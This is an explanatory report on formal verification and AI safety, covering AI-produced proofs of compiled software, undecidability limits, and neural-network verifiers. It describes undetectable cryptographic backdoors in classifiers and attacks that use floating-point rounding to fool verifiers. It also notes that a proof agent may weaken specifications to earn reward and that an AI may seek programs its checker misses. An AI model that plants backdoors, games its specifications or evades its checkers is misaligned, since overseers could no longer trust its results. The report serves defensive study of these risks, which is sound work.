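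Language models then improved quickly. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert was surprised that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could complete many complex proof steps alone, though it still needed a human "project manager". Category Labs, which works on blockchain software, spent four person-weeks in July 2025 proving by hand that every transaction its system accepts can pay its fees. The company has since written that it would not be surprised if AI agents could now do more than 95 per cent of that proof.

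In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, reported that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 existing open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). All of the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes.

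Each fuzz test uses a harness, a small program that passes an input to the library. The researchers automatically converted these tests into specifications. For 239 entry points, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally on every input up to 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers put in their own code), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A fuzzer tests inputs one at a time and could never cover them all, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

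Because the proofs are about machine instructions, nobody has to trust the compiler or model the meaning of C. Their world model is a mathematical description of Linux running on RISC-V, a comparatively simple type of processor. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives the total as about 180 million lines in Rocq, the proof language formerly called Coq. A binary of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. At the seL4 team's pace, 180 million lines would have taken roughly 4,000 person-years. Although no human team could have attempted this work, that figure exaggerates the gain, because machine-written proofs may be longer than necessary and absence of crashes is a much weaker property than functional correctness.

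The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes. The bugs included logical errors and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. In one case, Claude went beyond proving the absence of crashes and proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to its published standard.

The guarantee for the 123 libraries rules out crashes but not wrong answers, and it doesn't cover code that no harness reaches. It also applies to binaries that few people use. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes the researchers' acknowledgement that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", and with a different standard C library. Those versions contain different instructions, so they need separate proofs.

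### Other proofs about compiled programs

Leip's project at the security company Zellic deals with x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers, whose instruction set is much harder to model than RISC-V's. For example, the standard routine for comparing two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the x86 version that Leip's team analysed. In about six weeks, the team built a model in Lean and used it to prove a theorem covering one program from launch to exit. The team proved that every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way, though a run may still crash before that point. The theorem assumes one specific processor, an operating system that does not refuse requests for memory, and no outside interference with the program.

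Google DeepMind chose a more prominent target, the messaging service Signal, and a property that goes well beyond the absence of crashes, since a program can run without crashing and still leak a secret. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that the company's AlphaProof Code agents verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. They put the proof at more than three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives a figure of about 6.5 million. The verified program was a harness for one-to-one sessions and messages, so the theorem does not cover all of Signal's library.

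### Cheap proofs of the wrong thing

When AI writes the specification as well as the proof, a checker can accept a theorem that is true but useless. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example. Researchers asked an AI system to express in Lean a deliberately wrong step, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Since anything follows from a premise that is never true, Lean would accept a proof of the wrong step.

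Such mistakes are common. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements, of which 89.5 per cent compiled but only 60.5 per cent had the intended meaning. Tolmach and Klaus also warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. This was less of a risk in the work on the 123 libraries, because "does not crash" means much the same for every program and people had already written the harnesses.

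Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points to a social check that is disappearing. When a proof took years, researchers staked their reputations on it, and readers could assume that the result was not trivial. Proofs that take little effort don't give readers that reassurance. Keles also notes that even proofs about binaries rely on large models of the processor and of Linux. Keles wants people to say which properties have been proved, and of what, instead of speaking of "formally verified software". This recommendation seems right, because "Signal is verified" would suggest far more than the theorem covers.

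### Two predictions from 2024

In 2024 Omohundro and Andrew Dickson, a critic of provable safety, argued online about how much AI would help formal verification. Omohundro cited a forecast from specialists that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and he expected a surge of safety applications to follow. Dickson argued that AI progress would not help in time.

The forecast about theorem proving was correct and, if anything, too cautious. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely autonomously, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had begun a multi-year effort to do the same in 2024. Claude's proof has 13 million lines of Lean and took about six billion output tokens (word fragments). Claude had a human proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to follow, but there was no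 proof of the Riemann hypothesis until Alpöge, working with Claude, found the Lean proof that Lean's community certified in November 2026.

Omohundro's expectation about applications has come true for software. The work on the libraries and on Signal is real security engineering, and it came within about two years of the forecast. Dickson was therefore wrong about the search for proofs. Whether the proofs are coming "in time" is harder to judge, because AI has also become good at finding and exploiting bugs, and most software still has no proof. A better theorem prover would not resolve Dickson's other objections, which concern models of the physical world.

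### Why this does not reach the weights

Finding the proof is no longer the main obstacle to verifying code that somebody has written, provided that someone can state the property and model the machine. The advice not to verify existing code is also much less convincing now. It might seem that trained networks could be verified too, since a binary of 18,000 instructions is nearly as unreadable as a table of weights, and Claude found the invariants it needed in one without help from the original programmers.

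But a binary still contains the logic that programmers wrote to make it safe, whereas nobody wrote such logic into a network's weights. For instance, a program compares a length with a limit before it writes to memory, and the compiler keeps that comparison in the binary, where a prover can find it.

The property is also harder to choose. The method from the 123 libraries could show that the program that runs a language model never crashes, whatever weights of the right size it loads. That would be useful against hackers, but like any theorem about the code alone, it would hold whether the model was harmless or dangerous. A property that separates harmless models from dangerous ones has to concern what the outputs do in the world, and no existing collection of tests defines that as clearly as a crash is defined. A language model lacks the short specification and separate parts that made CompCert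 manageable.

A prover also cannot prove a theorem that is false. Many of the libraries had bugs, and someone had to fix them before the theorem was true. A programmer can add a missing check in one place and leave the rest of the program alone. If a network gives a dangerous output for some input, a search that takes little compute may find that input sooner, but there is no faulty line of code to correct. Further training may remove the failure, but it changes the weights, so any earlier proof about them no longer applies.

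Proofs that are easy to produce can still secure the written code around a trained network. In the HACMS vehicles, seL4 protected the flight controls from anything in the Linux partition, where the camera application ran and where a trained network could run too. The proof would rule out the network tampering with the rest of the aircraft, but it would not establish whether the network could recognise a person in the camera's picture, because that depends on the network's weights.

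## Do undecidability results rule guarantees out?

Several researchers argue that guarantees about advanced AI are mathematically impossible, no matter how good proof search becomes. Most of their arguments build on two old theorems that limit what one program can determine about another.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing's 1936 work showed that no program can do this correctly for every program. Suppose such a program existed. It would then be possible to write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behaviour and does the opposite. The second program would run forever if the prediction were "stops", and stop if the prediction were "runs forever". The prediction would be wrong either way, so the first program cannot exist.

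Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every property of the function a program computes, except properties that all programs have or that none has. Applied to safety, the proof converts any program M into a new program that runs M to the end and then does something forbidden. The new program is safe exactly when M never stops, so a procedure that could decide whether any given program is safe would also solve the halting problem. Kang and Kim point out that "never escapes" describes what a program does while running, not the function it computes. Rice's theorem therefore does not strictly cover this property, but the same construction shows that it is undecidable too.

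Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The safe stays closed forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. The program passes any test that stops before 4 × 10¹⁸, because there is no counterexample below that number.

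The theorems rule out a procedure that always finishes, is always right and handles every program, but they allow one that sometimes answers "don't know", and they allow a proof about one particular program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), makes this point against a 2021 paper that used computability theory to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligence. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable, and the seL4 proof covers a much larger program. Some safe programs have no safety proof in a given theory, but that is no reason to think a carefully designed program is one of them.

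### Exploits have witnesses

Kang and Kim describe an asymmetry between attack and defence. An exploit is a finite witness that a program is unsafe. It consists of an input and the number of steps after which the violation occurs, so anyone can confirm it by running the program. The absence of exploits has no such witness, and a list of failed attacks, like a list of passed tests, does not prove that a program is safe.

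Pérez-Acle considers a still harder requirement, that every request must eventually get an answer. A finite record cannot confirm that a program obeys this rule, because the next request may go unanswered, or that it violates the rule, because a late answer may still arrive. Pérez-Acle therefore advises requiring, where possible, something a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts.

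Better AI does not remove the limit. Kang and Kim study systems in which a model proposes exploits, a checker tries each one, and a computable rule determines when to give up. They prove that any such system reports "no exploit found" for infinitely many unsafe programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could list those in a table, and the system plus the table would decide safety for every program, which is impossible. The argument also applies to a model trained on every exploit ever written.

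The same kind of model can also search for a proof of safety, and any proof it finds is conclusive. Within a given budget, a better model finds more of the proofs that exist, as the work on zlib and Signal showed.

Kang and Kim say that once a proof exists, the risk moves to four places. Three are familiar parts of the trusted base: the checker, the specification, and the match between the model and the deployed system. The fourth is the consistency of the theory in which the proof is written, meaning that the theory never proves both a statement and its negation. Consistency is all that a safety theorem needs from the theory. If the theorem were false, there would be an exploit, and the theory could prove that the exploit works by following the run. The theory would then prove both the theorem and its negation. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory with enough arithmetic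 cannot prove its own consistency, so some trust is always needed. But every proof in the theory relies on the same assumption, which logicians have examined for a century.

### What changes when the system is finite

The proofs of these theorems require a program that can run for any length of time before it misbehaves. A feed-forward network, in which data passes once through a fixed series of layers, does the same amount of arithmetic for every input and then stops. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) note that if the network's input has L bits, one can check all 2ᴸ inputs, so whether it misbehaves is decidable.

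Whether the check is practical depends on L. If the car's network receives the gap and the speed as 16-bit numbers, there are about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and checking them all at a billion a second takes under five seconds. With 32-bit numbers, it takes 585 years. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the number of possible inputs has 1,889 digits.

The same boundary exists for transformers, the networks behind language models. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether any input makes a text-classifying transformer give a particular answer. The question is undecidable for an idealised version that calculates with numbers of unlimited size. It becomes decidable if the inputs have a maximum length or if each number has a fixed number of bits, as on real hardware. Decidable questions can still be impractical to answer. For a simplified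 transformer with fixed precision and inputs of any length, *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that answering such questions can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

Putting a network in a loop can bring undecidability back. Melo and colleagues observe that a language model might never produce the token that ends its answer, which is why developers cap the length. They add that an agent built around the model introduces another loop, and they suggest a counter that forces the whole system to stop. A proof is sometimes still possible for a system with a loop. The car's controller runs in a loop, and its invariant holds for a drive of any length.

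A time limit makes the safety of every program decidable, but Pérez-Acle proves that deciding it can still be slow. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted. A checker that is right about every program must therefore take about as long on this one as running the program to the time limit would. The proof requires a program that contains the checker and has time to run it. One pass through a fixed network cannot run a checker that needs more computation than the pass itself, so the theorem matters more for code that an AI agent writes than for the agent's weights.

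Such programs are also rare among random ones. In Pérez-Acle's sample of 2.2 million, about 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught all of them. This is little evidence about an AI system with an incentive to get past its checker, because the system may look for exactly the programs that random sampling misses.

### A complexity argument that does not reach its conclusion

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues that any fixed verifier must fail to certify some compliant behaviour, however much computing power it has. Hasan encodes one interaction as a string x that contains an input, the system's output and the policy. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. K(x) is low for a million zeros and almost always high for a million random digits. Hasan models the verifier as a sound formal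 theory whose proofs a program can list.

Hasan proves that, once n is large enough, the theory cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy and K(x) > n". Otherwise, a short program could go through the theory's proofs, stop at the first proof of such a statement and print the x it mentions. That program would consist of a fixed part plus the roughly log n bits needed to write down n. So x would have a description much shorter than n, which contradicts K(x) > n. From this Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above any given complexity.

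That conclusion does not follow. The theorem is about a statement with two parts, one about complexity and one about compliance. Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that the complexity part is unprovable for large n, but a verifier has to prove only the compliance part. Suppose the car's sensor reports the gap to a million random decimal places. The interaction is then extremely complex, but the braking test is still simple arithmetic, and the worked calculation is a proof. The same is true whenever a finite calculation can determine whether an output complies, which includes any bounded network with a computable policy. Hasan's own remedy, attaching a proof to each output, works only if those proofs exist.

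### Safe, trusted and general

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can have all three properties in their title. Their theorem is correct for these definitions:

- A system is safe if it never gives a false answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem that a person can provably solve.

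The proof uses a program that queries the system on whether the program itself always stops. If the answer is yes, the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops at once. A safe system cannot answer yes, because that answer would be false, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts that the system is safe can prove this in two lines, but the system can never give that answer.

"Accurate" would be a better word than "safe" here, because a system could meet the definition and still cause great harm. Limiting the running time does not avoid the problem, because the result also has a finite version. For any limit of T steps, there is a program that provably runs longer than T, but a safe system cannot confirm this without running for almost T steps itself.

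However, the argument applies only to systems that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the system. A network that takes a gap and a speed as input does not answer such questions, but a verifier does. The theorem means that a sound verifier must sometimes fail to approve a safe program. This is tolerable because a safety guarantee requires only that every program the verifier approves is safe.

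In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the broader claim that no algorithm can certify all AGIs infallibly, completely and with a manageable amount of computation. The paper defines an AGI as a system that can carry out any computation and modify itself without limit. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, but argues that an AGI would not stay fixed and that no algorithm can decide in every case whether it would still be safe after its next modification.

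This result, too, is about every case. Engineers could reject any modification that comes without a proof, though they would lose some harmless improvements. Gumbau Mezquita rightly regards such measures as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness, but the same restriction already applies to the car, whose network needs a new proof each time it is retrained.

### Backdoors that no efficient test finds

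Cryptography sets a limit that does apply to finite networks with finite inputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested sum, so that the classifier approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient (polynomial-time) algorithm can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one.

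| Form of undetectability | What the tester may use | Models covered | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The classifier's answers to chosen inputs | Any classifier | Digital signatures are secure |
| White-box | The weights and training data as well | Models built on random Fourier features, and networks with one hidden layer | Certain lattice problems, or finding a sparse pattern in noisy data, are hard |

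In the white-box constructions, the company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Nobody has shown that this can be done when training large language models.

Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a significant obstacle to certifying robustness, the property that small changes to an input leave the output unchanged. Suppose a training method always produces robust classifiers, but someone has an undetectable backdoor for it. An efficient, sound verifier must reject the backdoored classifiers, which are not robust. It must then also reject nearly all the classifiers trained without a backdoor, because otherwise its verdicts could be used to detect the backdoor.

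If an efficient, sound verifier can certify that the networks a training method produces are robust, nobody can hide this kind of backdoor among them, because the backdoored networks would fail the check. The trainer can help by supplying a proof certificate with the weights. The backdoor result is therefore most serious for a customer who receives an arbitrary network from someone untrustworthy.

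The attacker also needs considerable access. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples cannot obtain cryptographic protection. If training can learn a secret trigger rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can recover the rule by running the same training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted recovery. But defenders first have to suspect that there is a trigger, and they may then struggle to obtain examples of it.

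Goldwasser and colleagues discuss one remedy, which is to have the trainer prove that it ran the agreed algorithm with honestly generated random numbers. Such a proof takes far more computation than the training. It would rule out tampering, but an honestly trained network can still be unsafe.

### Designing for proof when the system is trained

The usual reply to undecidability is that nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro argues for designing systems "so that their safety *can be formally verified*". Melo and colleagues propose starting with components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This gives infinitely many provably safe systems, though it leaves out some safe ones.

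Pérez-Acle states the exact requirement for a gatekeeper, which is a checkable set that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. It can admit or refuse any other program. The Linux kernel already works this way for eBPF programs, which are small extensions that users can load into it. Its verifier admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest.

The reply is harder to apply to trained systems because the trainer does not write the weights directly. If a safety proof fails, the trainer can change the data, the objective or the architecture, but cannot write the reason for safety into the weights.

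A network's architecture can guarantee some properties whatever its weights are. In an example from Melo and colleagues, a network that should output a probability ends with a function that keeps its output between 0 and 1. The car's network could likewise end with a fixed step that replaces its output with full braking whenever the test on the gap fails. This step would be the same safety filter placed inside the network, with the same limits.

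Developers can train networks repeatedly and keep one that a sound verifier accepts. Neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's rules this out, because the verifier is allowed to reject any number of safe networks. This approach works if training can find a network that performs well and that the verifier accepts.

Both methods need a definition of acceptable behaviour, which is hard to give for a general-purpose language model. Melo and colleagues assume a "judge function" that determines whether any given output is acceptable for a given input, and they regard defining it as the main practical difficulty. For the car, an inequality defines acceptable behaviour, and the remaining obstacle is the amount of computation needed to check the weights against it.

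## Can a trained network itself be verified?

A controller with two 16-bit inputs is small enough to check on every input, but even a small image has far too many possible values. Neural network verification works with sets of inputs instead. A query consists of a set of inputs and a condition on the output, and the verifier tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the set. For the car, the query is whether the network brakes fully at every speed and gap where the braking test fails.

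### Bounding a small network

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units of the common design that replaces negative sums with zero, known as a rectified linear unit or ReLU:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂.

The query is whether the output y is at most 1.5 for every allowed input. It is, because y is the distance between x₁ and x₂, which can't exceed 1. A verifier has to prove this bound from the weights.

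The simplest method, interval bounds, carries a range of values through the network one layer at a time. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and so does h₂. Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows h₁ and h₂ to both be 1 at the same time. In fact h₁ is 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and then h₂ is 0.

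Linear bounds keep track of this dependence. If the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the output never rises above the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 1, this gives h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels the inputs and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves the property. Bound propagation applies the same idea to deeper networks, layer by layer.

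Branch and bound divides the problem into cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ is exactly 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so even plain intervals give y ≤ 1. If x₂ ≥ x₁, the same argument holds with h₁ and h₂ swapped. The two cases cover every input, so y is never more than 1.

Either linear bounds or a split is enough for this query, but harder queries need both. Suppose the network instead outputs (x₁ + x₂ + y)/2. This equals the larger of the two inputs, so it is also at most 1. Linear bounds alone give an upper bound of 1.5, because they allow x₁, x₂ and y to all equal 1. After a split on the sign of x₁ − x₂, the output simplifies to x₁ in one case and x₂ in the other.

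| Output | Upper bound from intervals | From linear bounds | From linear bounds after one split |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂ + y)/2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

A full verifier starts by computing bounds. If they are too loose to prove the property, it picks an undecided unit, meaning one whose input could be positive or negative, and splits the problem into two cases by the sign of that input. It computes new bounds for each case, discards any case in which the property is proved, and repeats the process on the rest. Most tools also search for a counterexample, and finding one settles the query at once. When a case has no undecided units left, the network is a linear function there, so an exact answer is easy to compute. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it settles every query given enough time.

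The difficulty is that each undecided unit can double the number of cases. In the example, one split fixed the signs of both units because both depend on x₁ − x₂, but in general the sign of one unit need not settle the sign of another. Tighter bounds reduce the number of cases by proving whole regions early and by fixing the signs of units before any split.

### The aircraft networks

The founding example is a set of networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had been using a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and that size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. To replace the table, they trained 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues set out to prove properties of these networks.

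Each network takes in five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It has 300 ReLUs in six layers and scores five possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The advisory with the lowest score is the one given. These networks are unusually well suited to verification, because people can describe dangerous situations directly in terms of the inputs, and the lookup table shows what the advice should be.

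Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be wrong for its input, repairs these mismatches one by one, and splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only after five repairs.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
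| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11.1 hours |

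The counterexample was a real disagreement with the lookup table. Simulations had also shown it, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring option when the other aircraft is far away. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but on reflection people judged that behaviour acceptable, so the specification was wrong.

Two leading general-purpose solvers, CVC4 and Z3, solved none of eight simple queries about such networks, even with four hours for each query. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. Its searches stayed far below the worst case of 2³⁰⁰ combinations because splitting on about a tenth of the units often determined all the others.

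Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether many statements of the form "at least one of a, b and c is true" can all be true together. A single ReLU can represent each statement, because 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 if any of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

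These theorems concern the advice alone. Whether aircraft that follow it will miss each other also depends on how they fly.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, tests the available tools on equal-cost hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools in its final ranking, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors, won in both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track (94 per cent), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

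Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them. Part of the gain over Reluplex comes from faster hardware. The competition also included 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four tools settled every one, so NP-completeness did not make verification impractical at that size.

The winner's results varied greatly between benchmarks:

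| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

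The overall figure of 94 per cent depends on which queries people submitted. Nearly a third concerned the tiny sentence classifiers, and without them the figure falls to 91 per cent. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries a standard attack and then linear bounds without splitting, still settled 46 per cent.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner settled every query about VGGNet-16, though some of those queries allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, yet more than a third of the queries about them remained open. Transformers are harder to bound because they combine more kinds of nonlinear operation, and the benchmark's designers had also removed the easy queries. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, but the benchmark is a weak check on that claim because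 its designers had also removed queries with known counterexamples.

AI has made it easier to build verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It took second place, settling 3,108 queries with no incorrect results recorded. A small team can now match years of specialist engineering, though the problem of multiplying cases remains.

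Among the other tools, the organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. The competition does not yet require a proof certificate when a tool reports that a property holds, though the organisers name this as a longer-term goal, so relying on such a result currently means trusting the whole verifier.

### Proofs about real numbers, networks that round

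Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds as it calculates, so the order of additions can change the result. Working from left to right in standard 64-bit floating point, a computer gets 1 for 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 but 0 for 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, because 2⁵³ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format can hold.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this effect into an attack, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable to it. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the machine's arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. A sum like the one above can act as a switch, with one value in exact arithmetic and another on the target machine. In their illustration, the switch makes a classifier swap its two classes, so a verifier can correctly certify the exact version of the network while the deployed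 version gives the wrong answer for most inputs.

Careful rounding inside the verifier does not solve this. Rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up guarantees that the verifier's interval contains the exact result, but the deployed machine may return a different result. In the example, a verifier that adds in the second order gets an interval containing only 1, while a machine that adds in the first order returns 0. On parallel hardware, the order can change between runs.

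An attacker doesn't always need control of the weights. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes an attack that leaves a trained network unchanged and searches for images that violate a complete verifier's guarantee. Katz and colleagues had already acknowledged that Reluplex could not guarantee soundness because it used floating-point arithmetic for speed.

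The attack with chosen weights matters most to someone who receives a network from an untrusted supplier, as do cryptographic backdoors. In an honestly trained network, rounding errors are usually small. Engineers could require the proof to hold with a margin, but they would also have to prove that the errors stay within it.

Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Verify the program that runs.** This approach analyses the network's code with its actual floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compared eight software verifiers on 912 tasks, and no tool correctly proved more than 76 of them. One of the best, ESBMC, settled 162 without an error in its basic configuration and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC settled 371 correctly but got 121 wrong.
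- **Change the arithmetic.** Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point numbers, whose rounding errors have a known limit, as a way to make proofs hold for the deployed network. Exact analysis can still be slow. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) gives a method for floating-point formats with a fixed exponent width that needs only a polynomial amount of memory, but a method of that kind may take exponential time.
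- **Use one definition for both jobs.** Developers usually convert a network from one format to another before verification, and its meaning can drift at each step. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a system in the proof language Lean in which execution and verification refer to the same formal description of the network. External software that runs the network remains an explicit assumption.

The competition has also tightened its rules. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated limits, so a tool that proved a property and another that "refuted" it could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to satisfy the limits exactly and ran each counterexample in a fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues note that this makes the results reproducible but does not remove the gap between real and computer arithmetic.

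### Why most properties are local

Many of the queries in the competition ask whether a classifier gives the same answer for every input close to a given one. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if changing each of x's numbers by at most δ never changes the label. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, changing each colour value by at most one brightness step gives up to 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with 1,466 digits. A proof of robustness at that image covers all of these variants, but no other images.

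This restriction exists mainly because nobody can write a full specification, such as a formula for the set of all images that show a stop sign. But researchers can reasonably assume that a picture of a stop sign still shows one after an imperceptible change, so they take a labelled picture and prove that the network's classification stays the same for all pictures sufficiently close to it. This establishes only stability, and a network that gives the same wrong answer for all of those pictures would also satisfy the condition. The proof also doesn't cover the next picture the camera takes, which needs its own proof.

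Small neighbourhoods also take less computation to verify, because fewer units can change sign within them. At one ACAS Xu input, Reluplex proved robustness in 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 but needed four hours for δ = 0.1. Proving global robustness, which covers all inputs at once, requires two copies of the network side by side, and Katz and colleagues could do it only for small networks. Even realistic kinds of disturbance can be tiny in practice, as in one competition benchmark where a robot's camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre.

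Properties that cover a wide range of inputs are mostly found in networks with few inputs that have a physical meaning. Besides the aircraft networks, the 2026 competition included controllers with two to six state variables, and the tools had to check a safety condition for these across the whole permitted range.

Language models have neither advantage. Sentences have no natural measure of a small change, since adding "not" can reverse the meaning while a complete rewrite can preserve it. The model outputs a probability for each possible next token, but harm depends on what a long series of tokens means to a reader. One could prove that replacing a word with any synonym from a list leaves the most likely next token unchanged, but this would give little assurance that the full answer is safe. One could also try to prove that a forbidden string never appears, but a simple output filter can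 enforce that without analysing the weights.

The competition's only language benchmark, safeNLP, shows how far current methods are from verifying a language model. It has two networks, each with a single hidden layer of 128 units. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical queries. A separate language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier never examines that model. The researchers generate variations of a sentence, convert them all, and draw the smallest box that contains the results. The verifier then checks whether the network classifies every point in the box correctly. Such a box can contain points that match no sentence, and an unusual paraphrase may fall outside it. Even though the designers had trained the networks to withstand attacks within these boxes, 662 of the 1,080 properties were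 false.

### Training networks to be verifiable

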